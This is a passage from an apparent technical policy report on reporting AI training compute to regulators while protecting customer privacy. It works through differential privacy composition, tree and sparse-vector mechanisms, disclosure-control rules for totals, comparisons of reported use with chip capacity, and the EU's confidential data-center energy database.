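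Neither side can choose the result, because the provider fixes its number before it sees the regulator's, and the regulator never learns the provider's number. The regulator therefore cannot remove the noise. An auditor bound by confidentiality could later open a sample of the commitments, repeat the calculation and compare the totals with billing records. Without that comparison, the procedure would show only that the provider had added the noise correctly to a figure that might be false.

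The provider might also claim a technical failure whenever it disliked the result. Requiring an exact check after every missing report would remove the benefit of doing so.

If providers draw the noise themselves, auditors can still look for patterns in the draws. About half of an honest provider's draws are negative, compared with three quarters for a provider that always draws twice and keeps the lower figure. In 100 reports, an auditor would expect between 40 and 60 negative draws from an honest provider and about 75 from one that always redraws. The test would catch repeated cheating, but it would not catch a provider that redrew the noise only once, for its largest customer.

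## Noise when reports repeat

Providers would probably report every month or quarter, so a recipient would soon have many noisy figures for the same customer. If the provider draws new noise each time, the errors partly cancel when the recipient averages the figures. A privacy guarantee that is strong for one report can therefore be weak after a few years. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014), a standard textbook, warns that no method can keep data private while answering a large number of questions very accurately.

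### How epsilon adds up

Suppose a provider adds Laplace noise with a scale of 10²⁴ FLOP to Damson's total every quarter. If two possible totals differ by up to 10²⁴ FLOP, the probabilities of getting the same report from each differ by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε = 1. When the noise is independent each quarter, the probabilities of successive reports multiply, so this limit becomes e^(kε) after k reports. This rule, that the ε values add up, is called basic composition. After 16 quarters the total ε is 16 and the limit is e¹⁶, or almost 9 million, so the guarantee provides very little protection.

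The total ε depends on what the guarantee must hide. *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes event-level privacy, which hides one event, from user-level privacy, which hides everything a person did. For compute, the corresponding choice is between hiding a change in one quarter and hiding a change in all of them. A change in one quarter affects only one report, so its ε stays at 1. But if Damson's usage is steady, the other 15 reports show roughly what it used in that quarter too. To hide Damson's usual level of usage, the provider has to count the ε of all 16 reports.

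The maximum share of crossings that can be detected rises with the total ε across reports. With 5% false alarms and ε = 1 per report, the maximum is 13.6% for one report and 95% for three.

The provider could keep the total ε at 1 by giving each of the 16 reports an ε of 1/16, but the noise would then have a scale of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator would flag Alder in 27% of quarters, even though its usage is only 0.3% of the threshold. Dividing ε this way also adds unnecessary noise if the regulator only wants to know Damson's typical usage, because the average of the 16 reports would have four times the standard deviation of a single report on the four-year average at ε = 1.

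Advanced composition gives a lower total for long series, in exchange for a slightly weaker guarantee. It adds a number δ to the right-hand side of the definition of differential privacy. This number has to be very small. Harrison and Leeman (2026), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, point out that a system that publishes the raw data of one person in n, chosen at random, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. Wang, in *Lecture 4 SVT, Linear Query Release (Part II) and Private Selection*, gives this formula for k reports at ε each:

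total ε = ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

When ε is small, the first term dominates, and it grows only with the square root of k. With δ at one in a million, 1,460 daily reports at ε = 0.01 have a total ε of 2.1, compared with 14.6 under basic composition. But for 16 reports at ε = 1, such as four years of quarterly reports, the formula gives 28, worse than the 16 from basic composition. At this δ, the formula never helps with fewer than about 28 reports.

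### Averaging the noise away

Suppose Damson uses 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in each of 16 quarters, and each report has independent noise with a scale of 10²⁴. Laplace noise with scale λ has a variance of 2λ², so one report has a standard deviation of about 1.41 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The average of 16 reports has a standard deviation of

1.41 × 10²⁴ / √16 ≈ 0.35 × 10²⁴

Damson is 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP below the threshold, or about 2.3 of these standard deviations. A regulator who flags customers by their average would flag Damson about 1% of the time, compared with 22% if the regulator used a single report. If another customer used 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP every quarter, averaging would reduce the regulator's chance of missing it from 30% to about 8%.

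Detection improves because the customers are losing privacy. After four years, the regulator knows Damson's usual usage to within about 8%, with 95% confidence.

Averaging also removes the most noise for the customers who matter least to the regulator. A training run typically lasts two to six months, so it affects at most three quarterly reports, which leaves the regulator little to average. A company that runs the same ordinary business on the same machines for four years gives the regulator 16 noisy reports of the same number.

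### Reusing stored answers

The provider can prevent averaging by giving the same answer as long as the customer's usage stays about the same. Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin (2017), in *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately*, describe a system of this kind that Microsoft built to learn how long people use apps on Windows 10. Each device sends one random bit a day, and longer use makes a 1 more likely. To stop Microsoft from averaging the bits, the device works as follows:

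1. It rounds the day's usage to one of a few values. Each device uses its own random offset for the rounding, and small changes in usage rarely change the result.
2. During set-up, it draws one random bit for each possible rounded value and stores it.
3. Each day, it sends the stored bit for that day's rounded value.

If a user's usage takes w different rounded values, the total privacy loss is w × ε, however many days the collection lasts. Ding and colleagues tested the rounding on 31 days of data from 3 million people. For each of two apps, more than 2 million people kept the same rounded value throughout.

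The guarantee is narrower than ordinary differential privacy because it applies only between users whose rounded values change on the same days. If a device's answer changes, Microsoft knows for certain that the usage changed, but not the old or new value. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that stored answers violate differential privacy for this reason. To partly fix this, the device can flip the stored bit with a small probability each day, which makes the date of a change less certain.

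A compute provider could store one noisy answer for each rounded total. It should not add the same draw of noise to every exact total, because a recipient could then subtract one report from another to find the exact change in usage. A recipient who also learned one exact total from another source could work out all the others.

For detection, the main drawback is that errors become permanent. If the stored noise puts Damson over the threshold, the regulator flags it every quarter. A customer that uses 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP every quarter has a 30% chance of never being flagged, whereas with fresh noise its chance of going unflagged for 16 quarters in a row is less than one in 100 million. Microsoft can tolerate permanent errors because it wants averages over millions of devices. At ε = 1, Ding and colleagues' formula puts the error in the average of 3 million users below about 2.4 minutes a day,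 with 95% confidence. For five users, the same formula gives an error larger than 24 hours.

A change in the stored answer also reveals when a customer started or finished a large job, which developers want to hide. Stored answers therefore protect customers with steady usage better than customers who train models occasionally.

### Running totals from a tree

A regulator who worries about runs that span several quarters may want a running total of each customer's usage. If the provider adds fresh noise to every running total, a change in the first quarter affects all of them, and so the noise has to grow with the number of reports. The binary tree mechanism avoids this. Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2010, at the same time as another team. In its usual form, it works like this for 16 quarters:

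1. The provider groups the quarters into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.
2. It adds noise once to the total of each block.
3. For a running total, it adds up the fewest blocks that cover the period. The total for 13 quarters consists of a block of eight, a block of four and a single quarter.

Each quarter belongs to five blocks, one of each size. A change in one quarter's usage therefore affects five noisy figures, and the provider has to give each figure one fifth of the total ε. In general, T periods require 1 + log₂ T block sizes, and no running total needs more blocks than that. The 2010 version arranges the noise slightly differently, so that the figures in memory stay protected even if someone breaks into the system once.

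The tree works for amounts of computing as well as counts of events. *A Fast Gaussian Mechanism under Continual Observation, with Applications* (2026) defines the problem for any number that changes by limited amounts. But the tree helps only in long series. The table gives the standard deviation of the next-to-last running total, which needs the most blocks. The total ε is 1, and the standard deviations are in units of the largest change in one period that the guarantee hides.

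| Number of periods | Fresh noise on every running total | Adding up noisy single-period figures | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (quarters for 4 years) | 23 | 5.5 | 14 |
| 1,024 (days for 2.8 years) | 1,450 | 45 | 49 |
| 32,768 (hours for 3.7 years) | 46,000 | 256 | 88 |

For quarterly reports, the tree is worse than adding up the noisy figures for each quarter. With daily reports the two are about even, and the tree is clearly better only with hourly ones. The tree is also a poor way to check a quarterly threshold. If the provider hides changes of up to 10²³ FLOP a day, about what Damson uses, the sum of 90 noisy daily figures has a standard deviation of 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With a tree for 1,024 days, a single block has a standard deviation of 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and most 90-day periods need several blocks.

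Until 2026, nobody knew whether another method could do much better than the tree on long series. The tree's largest error grows with the square of log T, but Dwork and colleagues had proved only that any method's error must grow at least as fast as log T. In September, Harrison and Leeman closed this gap with a proof that any method's largest error must grow at least as fast as the square of log T. *On GPT Astra's Proof of Lower Bound on Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Upadhyay, 2026) attributes the proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) separately proves the same growth rate, extending a weaker bound from July.

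The GPT-6 Astra proof uses a random series with a change hidden at a random point. If the running totals were too accurate, someone could search down a tree and find the change more often than the privacy guarantee allows. Both results hold even for a method that has the whole series in advance, so waiting until the end of the year to publish all the totals would not help.

The 2026 proofs are about how fast the error grows, and a better method could still reduce the error by a constant factor. With a few dozen reports, or even a thousand, that reduction could matter more than the growth rate.

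### Reporting only noisy crossings

Most customers never come near the threshold, so most checks produce the same uninteresting answer. The sparse vector technique takes advantage of this by charging only for crossings. Wang reproduces the basic version from Dwork and Roth's textbook. With Δ as the largest difference in any total that the guarantee hides, the steps are:

1. The provider adds noise with a scale of 2Δ/ε to the threshold, once, and keeps the result secret.
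2. At each check, it adds fresh noise with a scale of 4Δ/ε to the customer's total.
3. If the noisy total is below the noisy threshold, it reports "below" and goes on to the next check.
4. Otherwise it reports "above" and stops.

The whole series uses a privacy budget of ε, no matter how many times the answer is "below". Lyu, Su and Li (2016) explain why in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*. If every total were higher by Δ, raising the noisy threshold by Δ would make the same "below" answers at least as likely. The noise makes the original and raised thresholds almost equally likely, and one shift of the threshold covers all the "below" answers. Half of ε covers that shift, and the other half covers the final "above" answer.

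The method is not very accurate, however. The standard bound says that, with probability at least 1 − b, the provider gives the right answer in all k checks for totals that are further from the threshold than

8 × Δ × (ln k + ln(2/b)) / ε

Suppose the provider checks 1,000 customers with b = 5% and ε = 1. The margin is then 8 × (6.9 + 3.7) ≈ 85 times Δ. If the guarantee hides changes of up to 10²³ FLOP, the margin is 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as large as the threshold. The bound covers Alder and Birch, but the provider could wrongly report Cedar or Damson as "above", and the first such report would end the series for everyone. The provider could also miss a customer with up to 1.85 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

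The standard bound is looser than necessary because it allows as much room for the noise in the threshold as for the larger noise in the totals. Allowing for each separately reduces the margin to about 50 times Δ. *Unleash the Power of Ellipsis* (2024) improves accuracy further by using a different noise distribution.

Even so, the technique is a bad choice for checking many customers once. If a protected change affects only one customer's total, the provider can add independent noise of scale Δ/ε to each total, and the total privacy loss is still ε. With 95% probability, all 1,000 noise draws are then within 10 times Δ. Lyu and colleagues also found that the exponential mechanism is more accurate when the provider has all the questions in advance, as it would at the end of a quarter. This mechanism picks customers at random but strongly favors those with the highest totals.

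The sparse vector technique is more useful for checking one customer many times, because it hides a change of up to Δ in every total in the series. The table compares it with ordinary Laplace noise when both have a total ε of 1 and a 95% chance that every answer outside the margin is correct.

| Checks on one customer | Margin with Laplace noise | Margin with the sparse vector technique |
|---|---|---|
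| 16 | 92 × Δ | 52 × Δ |
| 1,000 | 9,900 × Δ | 85 × Δ |

A provider could therefore check a moving total every day for almost three years with a margin only about 1.6 times as wide as for 16 quarterly checks. But this advantage lasts only until the customer crosses the threshold. To report c crossings, the provider has to run the procedure up to c times with ε/c for each run, which makes the margin c times as wide. Elm, which crosses every quarter, would need 16 runs in four years. The provider would do better to stop after the first crossing and let the regulator ask Elm for exact figures.

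### Errors in published versions

The technique is easy to get wrong. Lyu and colleagues examined six versions, including their own, and found that only two gave the guarantee they claimed. A third gave a weaker guarantee, with a true ε about 75 times the stated one if it reports 50 crossings. The other three gave no guarantee at any finite ε.

One of the three versions adds noise to the threshold but not to the totals. If Damson uses exactly 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in each of two quarters, it must get the same answer both times. If it uses 9.1 × 10²⁴ in one and 9.3 × 10²⁴ in the other, the noisy threshold can fall between them, and the answers can differ. A recipient who sees two different answers therefore knows for certain that the totals were not equal, even though each may be only 10²³ FLOP away from 9.2 × 10²⁴. This version and one other report any number of crossings without counting any extra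 privacy loss.

The third version, from Roth's lecture notes *The Sparse Vector Technique* (2011), publishes the noisy total along with each "above". That total sets an upper limit on the secret threshold, so the argument that relies on shifting the threshold no longer holds. A provider can publish a figure safely if it draws new noise for the figure and sets aside a separate share of the privacy budget for it.

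Experts looking for these errors have also made mistakes. In *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique*, Chen and Machanavajjhala (2015) gave a proof that a general form of the technique was not private, but Lyu and colleagues found a mistake in it. A regulator that accepted noisy reports of threshold crossings would need specialists to check both the proof and the software.

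### Intervals, budgets and changing usage

More frequent reports give earlier warning but add noise. Suppose a provider has a fixed total ε for four years and switches from quarterly to monthly reports. The same ε must now cover three times as many reports. If the provider also protects changes one third as large, because a month is a third of a quarter, the noise in each report stays the same, but the usage it describes falls by two thirds. Adding up three monthly figures then gives a quarterly total with √3 ≈ 1.7 times as much noise as a single quarterly report. Adding up daily figures would give a quarterly total with about 9.5 times as much.

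Such a fixed total is called a privacy budget. A lifetime budget lets the provider make customers a clear promise, but the budget eventually runs out. At ε = 0.25 per quarter, a budget of 4 lasts four years, after which the provider must stop reporting on the customer or break the promise. A developer planning a very large run could wait until the reports stop. Renewing the budget every year avoids this, but the total ε then keeps growing. The total also grows if a customer opens a new account and the recipient can link it to the old one.

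*Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* (2024) offers a compromise in which the protection of older data weakens slowly. This would suit compute reporting quite well, because a developer has much more reason to hide last month's usage than the size of a run from three years ago.

The best method also depends on how often a customer's usage changes. Dwork and colleagues describe a way to publish a new figure only when the old one has become clearly wrong. The provider compares the old figure with current usage, adds noise to the comparison, and repeats the old figure if the difference is small. Privacy loss then depends mainly on how often usage changes, so a steady customer like Alder could lose little privacy over years of reports.

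The procedure stops after a fixed number of updates, so a customer that wanted to hide a large run could vary its usage sharply for a few quarters to use up the updates, then start the run. The provider could prevent this by reporting that the updates had run out, which would give the regulator a reason to ask for exact figures.

*Differentially Private Continual Release with Relative Error* (2026) describes a newer method that allows an error in proportion to the figure. The method runs the sparse vector procedure repeatedly with ever smaller values of ε, which add up to a fixed limit. A proportional error suits compute better than a fixed one because an error of 10²⁴ FLOP is small for Elm but more than 30 times Alder's entire usage.

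## Publishing only totals and other statistics

A provider can also publish statistics about all its customers together instead of reporting on each one. The table shows five common statistics for the provider with five customers.

| Statistic | How the provider calculates it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Add up all customers' usage | 7.163 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Average | Divide the total by the number of customers | 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
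| Median | Take the usage of the customer in the middle | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Count | Count the customers above 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 |
| Distribution | Count the customers in each band, with edges at 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP | 1, 1, 2, 1 |

None of these statistics includes a customer's name, but some still reveal facts about individual customers. The median is Cedar's exact usage. The average shows that at least one customer crossed the threshold, because five customers who all stayed at or below 10²⁵ FLOP could not average 1.43 × 10²⁵. If the same total had come from 1,000 customers, the average would be 7.2 × 10²² FLOP and would not show whether any of them had crossed the threshold.

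Statistics can also reveal more together than separately. The distribution shows that one customer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP but gives no upper limit. It also shows that the other four used between 2.1 × 10²⁴ and 2.11 × 10²⁵ FLOP in all. Subtracting that range from the total shows that the largest customer used between 5.1 × 10²⁵ and 7.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### What one customer can learn about another

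A total is an upper limit on what any one customer used. Elm accounts for 84% of this total, so an outsider who uses it as an estimate of Elm's usage would overestimate by only 19%.

Damson can do better, because it knows its own usage and can subtract it:

7.163 × 10²⁵ − 9.2 × 10²⁴ = 6.243 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This estimate is about 4% above Elm's true 6 × 10²⁵, well within the 30% error that the European Commission allows developers. Damson needs to know only that Elm is the provider's biggest customer, and competitors often know this.

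Elm learns less about Damson. Subtracting its own usage from the total gives 1.163 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 26% too high, so Elm can't tell whether Damson crossed the threshold. The closest estimate of this kind is always the one the second-largest customer can make of the largest customer's usage.

### Rules for withholding a total

Statistical agencies have the same problem when a region has only a few companies in an industry. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a European handbook on confidentiality, describes three common rules. In the table, S is the total, and x₁ and x₂ are the largest and second-largest contributions.

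| Rule | The agency withholds the total if | Result for the five customers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum count | There are fewer than n contributors (usually 3) | Publish |
| Dominance | The n largest contribute more than k% of S | Publish if n = 1 and k = 90, withhold if n = 2 and k = 90 |
| p-percent | S − x₁ − x₂ is less than p% of x₁ | Withhold if p = 10 |

The usual minimum is three contributors, because if there were only two, either could subtract its own figure from the total and get the other's exactly. A minimum count does not prevent approximate disclosure, however.

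A dominance rule that limits only the largest contributor's share doesn't prevent the second-largest from estimating the largest's figure. In the handbook's example, two companies contribute 50,000 and 49,000 to a total of 100,000. The total easily passes a rule that no company may contribute more than 90%, but the smaller of the two can subtract its own figure from the total and estimate the larger's to within 2%.

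The p-percent rule addresses this by allowing publication only if the second-largest contributor's estimate of the largest contributor's usage would be at least p% too high. Alder, Birch and Cedar together used 2.43 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4% of Elm's usage, so at p = 10 the provider has to withhold the total. With two more customers like Cedar, the smaller customers' combined usage would be 10.7% of Elm's, and the provider could publish the total.

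sdcTools prefers this rule to a dominance rule for the two largest contributors, which tends to withhold too much. For example, if two customers used 5 × 10²⁵ and 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and all others 6 × 10²⁴, the top two would have 94% of the total and fail a 90% limit. But the smaller of the two would overestimate its rival by 12%, which is enough at p = 10.

According to the handbook, agencies must keep the values of p and k secret. If the provider used p = 3, it could publish the total for the five customers. If Damson knew this value, it could infer that the three smallest customers together used at least 3% as much as Elm. That would lower its upper limit for Elm from 6.243 × 10²⁵ to 6.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only 1% above Elm's actual usage. Keeping these values secret is awkward for a regulator, which normally has to publish its rules.

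Withholding a total can also reveal information. If Elm had used 10²⁵ FLOP in the previous quarter and the others the same as now, that quarter's total would have passed at p = 10 and been published. A reader who then sees the series stop can guess that one customer has started something very large.

### Withholding other figures as well

Readers can sometimes calculate a withheld figure from the published ones. In another of the handbook's examples, an agency publishes the production of a whole sector, €56,600 million, and of two of its three subsectors, €47,600 million and €8,002 million. The third must be €998 million. To protect it, the agency has to withhold another figure, which is called complementary or secondary suppression. If it also withholds the €8,002 million figure, readers learn only that the two missing figures add up to €9,000 million.

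Suppressing statistics can remove a great deal of information. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) studies the main US census of employment and wages, which covers more than 10 million workplaces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics suppresses about 60% of the roughly 3.6 million statistics in the census tables. Tables of compute usage by country, industry and type of chip would probably lose an even larger share, because a few companies do most of the large-scale training.

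Suppression also requires all publishers to coordinate. The employment data have 54 owners, including the states, and each can release its own tables. Webb and colleagues warn that someone could combine one state's release with the federal one to undo the protection of another state's data. Compute statistics would have the same weakness. If a provider published its worldwide usage and every country but one published the provider's usage there, anyone could calculate the missing figure by subtraction.

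### Comparing one total with the next

Suppose Elm moves to another provider, and the published total falls from 7.163 × 10²⁵ to 1.163 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the other customers' usage stayed the same, the difference is exactly what Elm used. If their combined usage may have changed by up to 10%, a reader can still work out Elm's usage to within 2%. When a new customer arrives, a reader can estimate its usage from the rise in the total.

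Small customers are much safer. A 10% change in everyone else's usage would be about 18 times as large as the drop from Birch leaving.

The suppression rules don't prevent this, because they check each total separately. A quarterly total of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in which no customer used more than 6 × 10²⁵ easily passes the p-percent rule at p = 10. If a customer that used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP then leaves, the next total also passes. But if the remaining customers' combined usage changes by no more than 2%, the difference between the two totals gives the departed customer's usage to within 15%.

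Readers can also subtract one total from another for the same period. If a provider had only one Swiss customer, publishing a total for all customers and another for all customers outside Switzerland would reveal that customer's usage. The provider would therefore have to apply the rules to every difference that readers could calculate, including those calculated using figures that others publish.

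### Noise on totals over many people

Noise avoids some of these difficulties because the ε values of several noisy releases add up. Differential privacy works best when many similar people contribute to a total.

The amount of noise depends on the most that one person can contribute. If a million people each contribute between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5, the total is 500,000. At ε = 1, the Laplace noise has an average size of 1, or 0.0002% of the total. Adding more people makes the relative error smaller.

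Google uses this approach to study how people use AI on their phones. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe a system designed for billions of records a day. One application is Recorder, which transcribes speech on Pixel phones:

1. The phone encrypts a transcript and specifies which processing steps may use it. Only users who have agreed to help improve the app take part.
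2. Google's servers decrypt the transcript inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the operator should not be able to read.
3. A small language model, Gemma 3 4B, assigns the transcript to a topic.
4. The system counts the transcripts on each topic, adds noise and releases only the noisy counts.

Google's announcement *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) gives ε = 1 for its published chart of topics. It calls the guarantee "user-level", but Cheu and colleagues explain that the system currently protects a single upload. The total ε could therefore reach 10 for someone who sent ten uploads. Neither document gives a value for δ, the small additional allowance in the guarantee.

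The system also has to cap what one upload can contribute. A low cap distorts the total, while a high one requires more noise. If the analyst doesn't choose a cap, the system uses an estimate of the 83rd percentile of contributions. It computes this estimate from a random sample, which it leaves out of the final statistics. The method is designed to give the estimate a 90% chance of falling between the 73rd and 93rd percentiles.

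Even this estimate needs noise, because an attacker could mix one person's upload with 99 invented ones, chosen so that the exact 83rd percentile was that person's contribution. Invented data can also defeat a minimum count by making a group look larger than it is. For example, a company that wanted to see a rival's usage could open two small accounts with the same provider, so that a group with one real customer would appear to have three.

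Competing cloud providers could use trusted execution environments to add up their customers' usage without showing each other the individual figures. However, Cheu and colleagues note that their system does not yet prevent leaks through indirect signals such as timing and memory access. Also, if one customer is much larger than the rest, the published total would still roughly reveal that customer's usage.

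### Noise on totals over a few unequal customers

No cap works well for the five cloud customers. The table shows the results at ε = 1 if the provider counts each customer's usage only up to the cap.

| Cap per customer (FLOP) | Capped total (FLOP) | Share of real usage left out | Average size of the noise (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 95% | 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 70% | 10²⁵ |
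| 10²⁶ | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 0% | 10²⁶ |

With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the noise is typically larger than the total. Google's method of setting the cap near the 83rd percentile wouldn't help, because Damson is at about the 80th percentile of the five, and capping Elm at Damson's level would leave out 71% of all usage.

Business statistics are the closest existing case, because one hospital or factory can employ most of the workers in a rural area. In *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy*, Seeman, Sexton and Pujol (2023) calculated the error for totals of 1,000 very unequal records. In every setting they tried, the error exceeded the expected total by orders of magnitude, even with the best possible cap.

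With enough customers, the total is accurate despite the noise. If the provider had 200 customers like each of the five, the total would be 1.43 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and noise of 10²⁶ would be an error of 0.7%. That would be accurate enough for national statistics, but the noise would still be ten times as large as a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a regulator could not use the total to detect one.

Seeman and colleagues propose per-record differential privacy, which gives large records less protection than small ones. The agency publishes a formula for the privacy loss of a record of any size. Each company can use the formula to calculate its own loss, but outsiders can't because they don't know the exact size of the company's record.

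The agency splits every large record into pieces below some limit and adds noise as if each piece belonged to a different company. The researchers measure privacy loss with a number called ρ instead of ε, and this loss grows with the square of the number of pieces. If the provider splits usage into pieces of up to 10²⁴ FLOP, Alder has one piece, Damson has 10 and Elm has 60. Damson then loses 100 times as much privacy as Alder, and Elm loses 3,600 times as much as Alder.

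In return, the total becomes useful. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ and pieces of size up to Δ,

ρ = Δ² / (2σ²)

At ρ = 0.5 for an unsplit record, the standard deviation is 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.4% of the total. Anyone who knows the other four customers' usage can still estimate Elm's to within about 3%, with 95% confidence.

Seeman and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on artificial business records from the US Census Bureau. In one simulation at ρ = 1, half of the published totals were within 10% of the truth, and fewer than 1% of records lost more privacy than they would have under the ordinary guarantee. On the business records, all three sets of caps they tried produced errors far above acceptable levels for payroll and employment, while splitting produced much smaller errors.

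The few records that get weaker protection in exchange for this accuracy can lose a great deal of privacy. In *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy*, Finley, Caruso and colleagues (2024) give the example of a company with 10,000 employees, split into pieces of 10, whose privacy loss is a million times that of a company with five employees. They developed methods whose privacy loss grows much more slowly with size, in some cases only with the logarithm of size. They suggest that weaker protection may be acceptable for large companies because they often have to make public statements about the same figures. That argument holds for some cloud customers, but a private AI developer may publish nothing about its compute.

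### Protecting a range around each customer's usage

Webb and colleagues object that giving some companies strictly weaker guarantees than others is hard to defend as policy. They also think that earlier methods protect the wrong thing. A published statistic needs to keep competitors from learning too precisely how many people Disneyland employs, but it doesn't need to hide whether those employees are in the data, because everyone knows that Disneyland exists.

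They therefore define a range around each company's true figure and make the values within it hard to tell apart. The range can be the same percentage for every company, as in an earlier method by Haney and colleagues for protecting business figures. Webb and colleagues argue that a fixed percentage gives small companies too little protection and large ones more than they need. A range of 10% around an ice-cream shop's 3 employees runs from 2.7 to 3.3, which hides nothing. Disneyland Resort publicly gives its workforce as about 36,000, so it seems to need less than 10%.

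They prefer a rule based on square roots, which gives larger companies wider ranges in absolute terms but narrower ones in percentage terms. The table applies both approaches to the five customers. The table's square-root rule measures usage in units of 10²⁴ FLOP and protects any two values whose square roots differ by at most 0.38, which gives Elm a range of about 10% either way.

| Customer | True total (FLOP) | Privacy loss from splitting (Alder = 1) | Range under the square-root rule (FLOP) |
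|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 × 10²² | 1 | 0 to 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Birch | 4 × 10²³ | 1 | 0.6 to 10 × 10²³ |
| Cedar | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 | 1.1 to 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Damson | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | 100 | 7.0 to 11.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Elm | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5.4 to 6.6 × 10²⁵ |

The square-root rule gives small customers a lot of protection with little loss of accuracy in the total, but it is less convincing for Elm. Webb and colleagues chose it because outsiders can usually estimate a large company's workforce with a smaller percentage error than a small company's. Compute may be different, because an outsider who knows how many chips a developer has still has to guess utilization, and the guess can be wrong by the same percentage whether there are 1,000 chips or 100,000. A fixed percentage might therefore suit compute better than it suits employment.

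### Comparing reported use with capacity

Totals can still help find undeclared training if the regulator knows how many chips exist. The regulator estimates how much computing the chips performed and subtracts what customers and providers reported, and any remainder needs an explanation.

For a site with 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40% utilization for 90 days, the estimate is

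100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A missing run would stand out if it exceeded the error in this estimate. The last column of the table shows the largest site at which a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would exceed the error.

| Error in the estimate | Size of the error (FLOP) | Whole runs of 10²⁵ FLOP it could hide | Largest site for finding one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.3 × 10²⁵ | 9 | 10,700 chips |
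| 10% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3 | 32,000 chips |
| 1% | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 0 | 320,000 chips |

With a 30% error, the method is useless at a large site. A 1% error is only about a third of one run, but to get that close the regulator would have to know utilization almost exactly. If utilization could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the estimate for this site ranges from 1.6 to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a difference of 31 runs.

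Combining sites increases the number of runs that estimation error can hide. If the estimates for ten such sites have independent errors of 30%, the percentage error of their sum falls to about 9%, but the error in FLOP rises to 2.9 × 10²⁶, enough to hide 29 runs. If all ten estimates are wrong in the same direction, for example because the regulator assumed too low a utilization everywhere, the error is large enough to hide 93 runs.

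The regulator would do better to compare chip-hours, since nobody then has to guess utilization. The site has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilization takes about 6.9 million, or 3.2%. Providers bill by the hour, so they should be able to account for their chip-hours to within 3.2% or better. A dishonest provider could still claim that 3% of its chips were idle or broken. Electricity records would help check this, since idle chips draw much less power than busy ones.

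A perfect match between total reported use and total capacity shows that all the computing was reported, but not that it was reported truthfully. The totals would still match if a customer used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a new model but reported using it to run finished models for users.

### Data-center energy statistics in the EU

The EU already collects energy and water figures, but not compute figures, for individual data centers under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024). According to the law firm CMS's *Specification of the European publication obligations for data centres*, the rules apply to data centers whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kW. Operators enter each site's name, location, owner and performance figures in a European database.

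The public sees much less, because a clause in the regulation makes the information on individual sites confidential. Researchers get only national summaries, according to the Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, traced the clause to lobbying by Microsoft and DigitalEurope, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. In a position paper, the group had asked for "flexibility and additional safeguards" for some of the information operators would have to report (DIGITALEUROPE, 2024).

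Legal experts told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules, and critics have since challenged it in two ways:

- **In the European Parliament.** A group of 35 members, many of them Greens, asked the Commission to delete it, according to E&E News' *EU lawmakers push to scrap Microsoft-backed energy secrecy rule for data centers*.
- **Under international law.** Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) describes a complaint to the body that oversees a treaty on public access to environmental information.

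The case for secrecy depends on who uses the site. A data center with hundreds of customers could publish its annual electricity use without revealing much about any of them. If one developer uses the whole center, the same figure gives a rough estimate of that developer's compute, as the energy entry in the EU's documentation form does for a single model. A blanket secrecy rule protects both kinds of site equally. It also fails in a country with only one large data center, because the national total reveals that center's figure, just as a national phosgene total reveals the figure for a country's only plant.

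Some information on individual sites may become public soon. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a rating scheme for data centers above 500 kW, with the first labels due in 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*, 2026). The European Parliament and the Council had two months to examine the proposal. The labels will settle the dispute only if they show quantities such as annual electricity use, not just a grade. The Commission is also consulting on minimum performance standards until 14 December (ManagEnergy, *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026).

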